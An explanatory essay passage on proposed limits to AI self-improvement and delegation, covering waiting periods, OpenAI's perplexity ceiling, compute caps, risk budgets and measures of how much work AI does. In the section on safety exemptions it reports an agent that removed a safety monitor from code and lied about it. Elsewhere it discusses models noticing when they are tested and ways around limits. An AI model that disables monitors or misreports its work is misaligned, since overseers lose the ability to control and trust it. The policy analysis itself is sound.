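Each of these budgets covers one database, broker, mandate or user. Their sum can keep growing while every one of them holds. If $N$ people each run $a$ agents, and each agent may use an amount $B$ in every window of length $w$, the most that all of them can use in a time $T$ is

$$N \times a \times B \times \frac{T}{w}.$$

The software fixes only $B$ and $w$. Ten million people with three shopping agents each, at $100 a month per agent, could delegate $36 billion of purchases a year. If each person added a fourth agent, the total would rise to $48 billion, and no company checking the payments would have a reason to refuse one.

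Users can also split their accounts on purpose. An agent that has used up one $1,000 mandate can ask its user to sign another, and a trader who reaches the limit at one broker can open an account with a second. Employers do something similar when they spread a radiation dose over more workers. To prevent account splitting, someone has to know which accounts belong to the same person and add up their totals. FINRA finds that brokers sometimes fail to do this for one customer's accounts within the same firm.

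AI agents can start other agents without anyone opening an account. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions and start three more agents with the same rights. After five generations there are 364 agents, including the first, with a combined allowance of 36,400 actions. A developer can keep the total at 100 by making each new agent draw on its parent's allowance, so that a parent with 100 actions that gives away 30 keeps 70. The same method would work for spending limits, but the current version of AP2 does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

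As at Apple, a budget that renews sets no lifetime limit. A monthly budget of $1,000 allows $12,000 a year. That is reasonable for groceries, because last month's shopping does no lasting harm. But if each month of delegating work to agents leaves people a little less able to do it themselves, the harm accumulates, and a monthly limit on each agent does not prevent it.

The holder of a budget can usually raise it, too. This matters less in trading, where a broker that sets its limit too high may lose its own money, as Knight did. A firm that raises the limits on its AI agents gets faster and cheaper work, while other people bear much of any loss of human influence, so the firm has little reason to keep the limits low for their sake. A public body could set a common limit instead, but it would need to measure delegation across all these firms and users, and no payment company or agent developer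 can supply that measure from its own records.

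## Proposed speed limits on AI that develops AI

In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed industry-wide limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a rate limit, a law requiring a waiting period before each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could help develop its successors. OpenAI proposed a level threshold, asking developers to agree on levels of capability that none of them would pass until safety methods had caught up. Other researchers have suggested limits on computing power and on risk, some of which are closer to cumulative budgets.

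### Generations that keep getting shorter

The two proposals respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. In the full version, people would play no part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control of AI, because the methods for securing, monitoring and shaping each model would matter much more.

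Amodei thinks AI models cannot yet build their successors alone but may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A simple sum shows why people worry about speed in particular. Suppose the first generation takes $T$ months to develop, and each later one takes $1/k$ as long as the last because better models do more of the work. Then an endless series of generations takes only

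$$T+\frac{T}{k}+\frac{T}{k^2}+\dots=\frac{Tk}{k-1}$$

months. If the first generation takes 6 months and $k$ is 1.5, the total is 18 months. The tenth generation would take less than five days.

Nobody expects development to follow this formula for long, because training runs take time, chip factories take years to build, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But even the first few generations leave little time to react. In the example, the first three take nearly 13 months, and all later generations take another five and a half months combined.

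### The waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments; testing and auditing; "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same sort of access as employees; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

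The speed limit would be a waiting period that gives people time to study a model before it works on the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, gives the length as 60 to 90 days and adds that a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for any newly trained model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The company says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Unlike the postponement, which applies to one model, the waiting period would apply again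 with each new generation.

If a company did no work on the next generation during a wait of $w$ months, generation $n$ would be ready after

$$T\,\frac{1-k^{-n}}{1-1/k}+(n-1)\,w$$

months. The second term grows without limit, so an endless series no longer fits into a finite time. The table uses the same example as before. Its middle column gives the most times in a year that a new model could finish its wait, help build a successor, and pass the work on to that successor.

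| Wait | Most generations a year | Month in which the tenth generation is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 18 |
| 14 days | 26 | 22 |
| 60 days | 6 | 35 |
| 90 days | 4 | 44 |

The real delay would be shorter because the company could keep using its own researchers and older models. By METR's figure, even a company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would do about as much work as it would in 45 days with AI.

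The wait has the most effect when the loop runs fastest. A 90-day wait adds three months to a first generation that takes six. By the tenth generation, which would take less than five days to develop, the wait accounts for almost the whole cycle. The limit therefore has little effect now and becomes stricter as automation advances, without anyone changing the number of days.

The rule does not limit how much better each generation is. Four generations in a year would multiply capability, on some agreed scale, by about five if each is 1.5 times as capable as the last, and by 81 if each is three times as capable. The rule also gives companies a reason to take larger steps, since a company that combines its improvements into one release waits once instead of several times. Larger steps are also harder to study in a fixed number of days.

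The right waiting period depends on how quickly people can find a model's flaws, much as a ramp limit on a power grid depends on how quickly reserve plants can respond. Two weeks may be long enough for a standard set of tests, but even 90 days would be too short to catch a flaw that takes six months to appear.

### Which models have to wait

A waiting period needs a rule for what counts as a new model. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each had its own 90-day wait, the waits would overlap and all four models could do research by mid-February. The wait limits how many times improvements can build on one another in a year, but not how many models a company can make.

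Companies can also improve a model in small steps. Suppose a developer updates its research model ten times and each update makes it 2% better. No single update advances the frontier by much, but together they improve the model by 22%. American air pollution rules had the same gap when they allowed any plant whose own contribution was small enough.

The law could close this gap by comparing each update with the last model that completed its wait. With a 5% trigger, the third update would start a new wait. This would be an increment, as in clean air rules, with the last approved model as its baseline.

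Embedded evaluators could check compliance with a waiting period by inspecting the company's own records of which model worked on which research task, and an automatic block could reject research jobs from a model that was still waiting. These measures would be fairly easy to run inside one company. They would not stop an employee from asking the new model for advice and typing the answer into a research program by hand, though the employee would at least have read it.

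### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI's proposal starts from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI mostly draws on one process, the training of a very large predictor, and that progress in this process is the key to understanding how AI advances. He wants developers to share their models' perplexity.

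A language model reads text one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For example, if a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

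OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it has kept out of their training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report the results. The perplexity column here assumes natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
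| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or program read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes his wish for a standard that specifies the first limit and "what concretely we’d need to achieve before going beyond it", with further limits to follow.

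Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then set out the same idea as two principles, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first is an evolving limit on how far AI should surpass human abilities. This limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers must show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. They suggest that the first threshold should prioritize whether people can monitor the models.

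Pachocki urges haste because he expects safety work to fall behind. He thinks current methods of auditing models will become less effective as models get better at noticing when they are being tested. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI will probably help with safety research too, but he doesn't think it will help enough to match the full extent to which pretraining might accelerate.

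### Perplexity as a meter

Measuring a single company's progress on a fixed set of text is easy, but setting a limit for several companies is harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the choice of text also matters. A model that has seen a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's test than an equally able model that has seen less. If OpenAI published the test so that everyone could use it, developers could train on it.

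A bigger weakness is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. thezvi points out in the AI newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A ceiling set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have restrained hardly any of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably why his limits would also use other measurements.

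Even a perfect measurement would not show where to set the limit. Pachocki writes that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, makes a stronger claim, quoted by thezvi: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Earlier scores help little because nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so going from 0.76 to 0.70 may be a much bigger advance than going from 0.97 to 0.91.

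The scores improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI and computing, is concerned that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it held back only a small amount of text for the test. thezvi doubts that the measurement method explains the improvement but accepts that it could.

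### A speed limit and a ceiling compared

If safety research stalled, a 90-day wait with no extensions would let developers complete up to four more generations in the following year, and 40 in ten years, whether or not anyone had learned to monitor them. OpenAI's ceiling would require developers to stop once they reached it.

Below the ceiling, however, OpenAI's limit would have no effect. A developer with a model at 0.76 could reach a ceiling of 0.70 in a week if its systems found the necessary improvements that quickly, just as a factory can let its emissions rise towards a fixed national standard. The waiting period restricts that movement from the start, even if nobody knows which level is dangerous.

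A ceiling that rises with safety can turn into a kind of rate limit. Write $C$ for capability, $S$ for the state of safety methods and $L(S)$ for the highest capability that those methods can support. The rule is $C\le L(S)$. Once developers are at the ceiling, they can advance no faster than

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=L'(S)\,\frac{dS}{dt}.$$

The permitted speed of capability growth depends on how quickly safety methods improve, and is zero if they do not improve. This is a better basis for a speed limit than a fixed number of days. It resembles the condition for avoiding rate-induced tipping, which is that the system does not fall too far behind a moving state.

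But someone has to judge $S$, and a developer waiting at the ceiling with a finished design has a strong incentive to conclude that its safety methods are good enough. If the ceiling rose each time a developer reached it, it would not limit development. A count of days is much harder to dispute. A law could use both, with a minimum wait after each generation and a ceiling that stayed in place until an outside body confirmed the milestone. Amodei's agency would do part of this, since it could extend the wait for a model that people did not yet understand.

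So far only OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the common measure, and The Vanguard USA notes that Pachocki's post describes no other developer agreeing to it. Altman supports it, and *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

### Shares, older models and monthly risk

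By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had described several ways to slow the loop in which AI develops AI. In one, a developer would devote 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. In another, the developer could do research only with models at least nine months old. A third would limit the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month.

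The compute shares leave 5% for everything else, including research on more capable models. They would be fairly easy to check, because data centres already record which jobs run on which chips. The proposal itself raises the objection that fixed shares slow progress at the wrong stage. The cut takes full effect immediately, while people still do much of the research and can follow what the models contribute. Later, when AI systems do nearly all the research and get far more from each chip, 5% could be enough for very fast progress.

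The effect of the rule wears off. Suppose a company now uses 40% of its computing power for capability research, and the rule cuts that share to 5%, an eighth as much. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, its research computing returns to the original amount after three years. It remains three years behind where it would have been, but grows as fast as it did before the rule. A waiting period, by contrast, has a small effect at first and a large one later.

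The nine-month rule is also a waiting period, about three times as long as the longest one Amodei proposes. It would allow improvements to build on one another only about 1.3 times a year, and in the earlier example the tenth generation would take more than eight years. If the company has released the model, nine months is long enough for the public to find faults that the evaluators missed. But a model can also reach that age without being released. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so outside users might know little about a model by the time it qualified.

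The risk limit addresses the harm itself, but it covers one month at a time. If each of $n$ firms takes an independent risk $p$ every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $m$ months is

$$1-(1-p)^{nm}.$$

If three firms each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1-0.99^{51}$, or about 40%, even though every firm complied every month. For one firm alone it would be 16%, so most of the total comes from having three firms. If the firms' risks were strongly linked, for example because all three used the same faulty safety method, the chance would be closer to 16% than to 40%.

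A periodic limit therefore needs to be based on a limit on total risk, divided among the firms. To keep the combined risk over those 17 months to 5%, each of the three would have to stay at about 0.1% a month, a tenth of the proposed figure. Radiation experts likewise chose a tolerable lifetime dose first and derived the yearly limit from it. Calculating the total would also show whether going slower helps. If the firms halve their monthly risk but take twice as long to get through the dangerous period, the overall risk is still 40%. Slowing down reduces the total only if the extra time lets the firms cut their monthly risk by a larger factor than the period lengthens.

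The main problem with a risk budget is measuring the risk. A badge measures a radiation dose, but a firm can only estimate its risk of catastrophe from tests and expert judgement. A firm won't learn from experience in time that its estimate was wrong, because even with a true risk of 2% a month it would have a 78% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89% at 1% a month.

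### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, has proposed two limits on computation. The first is a cumulative budget of $10^{27}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) for training each model. The second is a rate limit, which would restrict a finished system to $10^{20}$ FLOP a second.

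A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would take about 32,000 years to use up the training cap. A cluster of 100,000 such chips at full speed would be working at the running cap, and would use up the training cap in $10^7$ seconds, or 116 days.

If the count restarted with each new model, a company could evade a training budget by training a model up to the cap, renaming it and continuing. Aguirre's rule for inherited compute prevents this by also counting the compute used for any earlier model from which the new one derives. Suppose a company uses $1\times10^{26}$ FLOP to refine a base model that took $6\times10^{26}$, with training data written by another model that took $5\times10^{26}$. The refinement alone is a tenth of the $10^{27}$ cap, but the total is $1.2\times10^{27}$, so the company may not build the model.

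Under this rule, a series of models that trained one another would share a single budget of $10^{27}$ FLOP, which would not renew with each generation. The rule is the closest of these proposals to a lifetime dose limit, and the only one that would by itself end a self-improving series. It depends on complete records of how every model was developed, including models from other companies, but developers who train on text from the internet may not know how much of it was written by AI systems, or by which ones.

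The European Union's AI Act also counts cumulative computation, but with a much milder consequence. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The developer can continue training but has extra duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Although the quantity is a running total, the rule works as a level threshold because it applies to each model separately. Training ten models with $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP each would use nine times the threshold amount in total without any model reaching it.

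Both rules weaken as developers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, then after two years a model trained within $10^{27}$ FLOP can do what would once have taken $9\times10^{27}$. Automated research would probably speed this up. One answer is to lower the cap on a schedule, but that requires forecasting discoveries. Another is to measure what the models can do. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A waiting period avoids the problem because its length does not depend on how efficient the model is.

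Efficiency also affects how many organisations a regulator must watch. As long as a frontier model needs a vast data centre, only a few companies can build one. If later models need a hundredth as much computing power, hundreds of organisations may be able to use AI to develop AI, and some will be hard to find. None of the proposals would work well in that situation.

### Rivals that do not wait

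A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to one that doesn't, a risk Amodei takes seriously. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is why he calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial".

The earlier formula shows how long a lead would last if only one side waited. Suppose American companies observe a 90-day wait and do nothing in the meantime, while a Chinese rival starts a year behind and never waits. The rival overtakes them at the sixth generation, or at the fourth if it starts six months behind. In practice, American companies would stay ahead longer because they could keep working with older models, but they would still eventually lose their lead if only they followed the rule.

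Amodei's reply is to protect the lead while seeking an agreement. He wants to keep export controls on chips and coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes the AI-incident hotline that the White House has arranged with Beijing. A hotline is useful after something goes wrong but does not slow AI development. An agreed waiting period would need inspectors or another way to find out which model was doing research inside a foreign company. A cap on computing power would be easier to verify from outside because large data centres are hard to hide.

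The value of a lead also depends on what a country fears. Delay does harm from the first day if its main fear is that a rival will get powerful AI first, but a country that fears losing control of its own systems gains nothing by reaching that point six months earlier. It can be worth giving up some of a lead to work on safety, and Amodei's September essay urges companies to use the time they gain wisely. However, companies and governments that disagree about the danger will disagree about how much of the lead to give up.

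### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep competitors out. His summary is "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

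The waiting period itself is fairly resistant to this kind of capture. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up. If the law fixes the number of days, officials also have little to decide. The objection is stronger against the agency's power to extend the wait, because the agency could hold back one company's model for months while a competitor's went ahead. A law could limit this by setting a maximum extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. Audits and embedded evaluators are harder on small companies, because they cost money however few customers a company has.

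OpenAI's ceiling would require more judgement, because somebody would have to decide whether a new way of monitoring models counts as a milestone. The people who understand that question best mostly work for the companies the ceiling would restrict. If those companies decide among themselves, they might also use the ceiling to avoid competing with one another.

Critics have also questioned the motive. One reaction quoted by Freedom Bunker implies that Anthropic is asking the government to stop a race that Google may be about to win. That may be part of the motive, but a company that only wanted to win would probably not have delayed its next model while Google was releasing four. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing its perplexity scores, which let competitors compare its models with their own.

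### Safety work as an exemption

Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety research, and the AI Futures shares set aside a quarter of computing power for it. If the newest model could not help with safety research during the wait, the wait would delay the work it is meant to make time for. But much of this research also helps make models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better engineer. A company could label such work as safety research, have the new model do it without waiting, and use the results in the next generation.

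Publication partly solves this problem, which is presumably why the AI Futures option counts only safety work that the developer publishes. Outsiders could check whether the research was really safety work, and the company would gain no private advantage from it. Competitors could use any results that helped improve capabilities, so publication limits cheating by one company better than it limits the speed of the whole field. Embedded evaluators could also check a sample of the exempt jobs while they were running.

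The exemption also risks giving a model nobody has studied yet access to the safety systems themselves. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Letting a new model propose changes to such systems during the waiting period would be safer than letting it make them.

### Preparing without slowing down yet

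A government could also prepare for recursive self-improvement without slowing AI development yet. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, calls whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over slowing down. Smith gave the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, space on the blog to discuss how seriously to take the possibility of recursive self-improvement and whether it justifies a slowdown.

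There are good reasons to prepare first. Delay harms patients and others who would benefit from faster research, and the evidence of a runaway loop is still limited. METR's finding of nearly doubled speed describes one company, and a single doubling is very different from repeated doubling. OpenAI attributes most of its own recent acceleration to ordinary research and investment. Preparation could include better security, better tests and regular measurements of how much AI speeds up research, which would be useful even if the loop never ran away.

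In the example with an 18-month total, a government that waited until the third generation to be sure of the trend would have just over five months left to draft a law, pass it and set up an agency, and Congress has seldom worked that fast. A government could instead pass the waiting period now but have it take effect only once AI assistance had multiplied the speed of research by, say, three. This would use a level threshold to trigger a rate limit. It would impose almost no burden before the trigger, but only if companies had already agreed on how to measure the speed-up and had opened their records to someone who could check it.

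## Measuring how much has been delegated to AI

A waiting period between AI models can be measured in calendar time, but a limit on delegation to AI would require a way to measure delegation. Companies and researchers have published several measures that might work, but their results differ widely, partly because delegation can mean at least four things.

### Four readings from one office

A measure of delegation could track the tasks AI does, the decisions no person reviews, the formal authority machines hold, or the work people could no longer take back. These measures can give very different results, as an insurance office shows.

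Suppose ten claims handlers each work 160 hours a month and together settle 1,000 claims, spending 1.6 hours on each. The insurer brings in an AI system and lets the team shrink to three. The system reads 900 of the claims and proposes a decision on each. Of the 480 hours the three handlers have each month, they spend 160 on the 100 claims they still settle themselves and 300 checking 300 of the system's decisions. That leaves 20 hours for the other 600 decisions, or two minutes each, so the handlers can sign them but don't have time to read the files.

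| What the meter counts | Share delegated |
|---|---|
| Claims on which AI proposes the decision | 90% |
| Claims that nobody properly reviews | 60% |
| Claims that a machine has formal authority to settle | 0% |
| Claims the staff could not handle if the system stopped | 70% |

The last figure is 70% because three people at 1.6 hours a claim can settle only 300.

These readings can also change separately. If the insurer gives the handlers other duties and they check only 100 of the system's decisions, the unreviewed share rises to 80% and the rest of the table stays the same. If trainees who have never settled a claim replace two retiring handlers, the share that staff couldn't take back rises to 90%.

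Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. If they are right, the 70% matters most and the 0% hardly matters. Most published measures, however, count tasks.

### The share of code that AI writes

Software companies have the simplest measure, which is the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The headline in The Decoder puts Claude's share at over 90%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI writes 50% of new code at Google.

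Each company counts its own code, and the results depend on what it counts. Suppose people write half of a program in 100 lines and AI writes the other half in 100 lines. AI's share is 50%. If the AI system has a wordier style and uses 400 lines for the same half, its share is 80%, although it has done no more of the work. Line counts also don't distinguish a programmer who accepts suggestions line by line from one who requests a whole program in a single sentence.

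A large share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in speed, either. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code but did not find that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 64% as long as before, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

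Outsiders can count some AI-written code themselves. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (recorded changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Such a count includes only commits that carry the tool's signature, so it misses those from users who turn the signature off.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which covers research and planning as well as code. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises forecasters for relying on trends that are easy to measure instead of asking how close AI is to doing AI research. The writers therefore listed more than sixty research tasks and used their own judgement to rate each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI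 automates it.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where no person is. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

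By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The series goes back to August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

These figures put at least 64% of the work at level 3, one level below the cutoff for the index. The boundary between "close direction" and supervision is a matter of judgement, so a slightly more generous grader could raise the index a good deal. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, each would be worth 0.26 points, and moving four of them from level 3 to level 4 would add about one point.

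### When two limits would have acted

A rise from about 1% to 26% in six months is 25 points, or a little over 4 a month. Suppose a regulator had set a rate limit of 1 point in any month and an increment of 10 points above the February baseline. The table shows when each would have been triggered, assuming the February reading was for mid-month, with a level threshold of 50% for comparison. Since only the two end points matter here, the table gives two possible paths between them. The index rises by the same number of points each month on one path and by the same percentage, about 72%, on the other.

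| Limit | Same points each month | Same percentage each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point in any month | after a week, in February | after 1.6 months, in early April |
| 10 points above February | after 2.4 months, in late April | after 4.4 months, in late June |
| Level of 50% | after about 12 months, in February 2027 | after 7.2 months, in September 2026 |

On either path the rate limit is reached first, and both it and the increment are reached well before August. The September date for the 50% level assumes that the same growth continued after August. A company that grew exactly at the rate limit would have reached 7% in August instead of 26%. It would use up the 10-point increment in December, after which the increment would be the stricter limit. Without the increment, it could reach 100% in a little over eight years.

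A regulator could not have enforced either limit on these dates, because Anthropic published the February and August figures together in September, when both limits had already been broken. A rate limit of 1 point a month requires readings at least once a month, each accurate to well within a point. Suppose each reading is typically off by 1 point in either direction, and the index's true rise is half a point a month. The measured rise would then exceed the limit in about one month out of three, even though the company had complied throughout.

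The choice of level also determines how much growth a limit can prevent. More than 90% of the work is already at level 3, so the share at level 3 or above can rise by less than 10 percentage points.

### How customers hand over work

Anthropic also publishes data on its customers, sorting conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. InfoCom's *Το εισόδημα καθορίζει την υιοθέτηση της ΑΙ, βαθαίνοντας το οικονομικό χάσμα* (2025) reports that "directive" use, in which people give Claude an instruction and it completes the task with minimal intervention, rose from 27% to 39% of conversations in nine months. Automation overtook augmentation for the first time, at 49.1% to 47%. Anthropic found automation in 77% of uses among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

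The percentages are shares of what people do with Claude, so they leave out work done without it. If someone writes 99 letters by hand and asks Claude to write the hundredth, their automation share is 100%. It is still 100% if they later have Claude write all hundred. The business figure also comes from early adopters, who may have chosen the tasks that were easiest to automate.

An AI may also fail at a task it is given. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A meter that counts requests would count a failed attempt as delegation even if the user then did the whole task.

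The time agents work without approval is harder to measure. Ftrain quotes an Anthropic study of turns in Claude Code, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. METR estimated from its tests that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two numbers measure different things, since an agent may finish five hours of human work in minutes. Tests like METR's also exclude human interaction, while in real use Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. A measure of delegation should track actual use, because a company can have a very capable system and let it decide little.

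AI models also do most of this sorting, but some of it can be checked mechanically. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared a model's labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. The records showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This is reassuring about simple labels, but there is no such record of who really made a decision.

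Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau and Eurostat ask a broad sample of firms whether they use AI. These surveys don't rely on an AI company's data, and they are good evidence of how widely AI has spread, including among firms that buy nothing from Anthropic. But they don't measure how much each firm delegates. A bakery that writes one advertisement with a chatbot and a bank that lets agents approve loans would both answer yes, and the result would stay the same if either later delegated ten times as much.

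### Conversations that may disempower the user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (January 2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to users instead of counting tasks. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

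A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. For example, the potential for distorting reality is severe if Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential is also severe for value judgements if a user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, and for actions if a user hands over many personal decisions.

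A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The main results were these:

| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions | each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
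| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations on software development | under 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |

Even these low rates can affect many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the last two rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to the chat to mention it.

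Over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of human ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every moderate case as mild would meet it but would miss most of the cases that a limit on moderate and severe cases is meant to count.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated conversations with such potential more favorably than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

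Raymond Douglas, one of the study's researchers, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study treats its subject as separate from the loss of influence across society. Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations. Society-wide disempowerment would be more permanent and would come from the structure of institutions. The study's definition also covers only what happens to a person, not what the person can still do. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS receiver does not count, unless the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

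Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. They also suggest that if the people in those teams keep accepting judgements that aren't their own, more and more important work will drift away from human values.

This study can't measure that wider loss. The insurance office's 600 unread claims would probably have a rate near zero, since they don't involve anyone's delusions or romantic relationships. Similarly, software had one of the lowest rates in the study, but AI writes most of the code at Anthropic.

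### New tasks and unequal decisions

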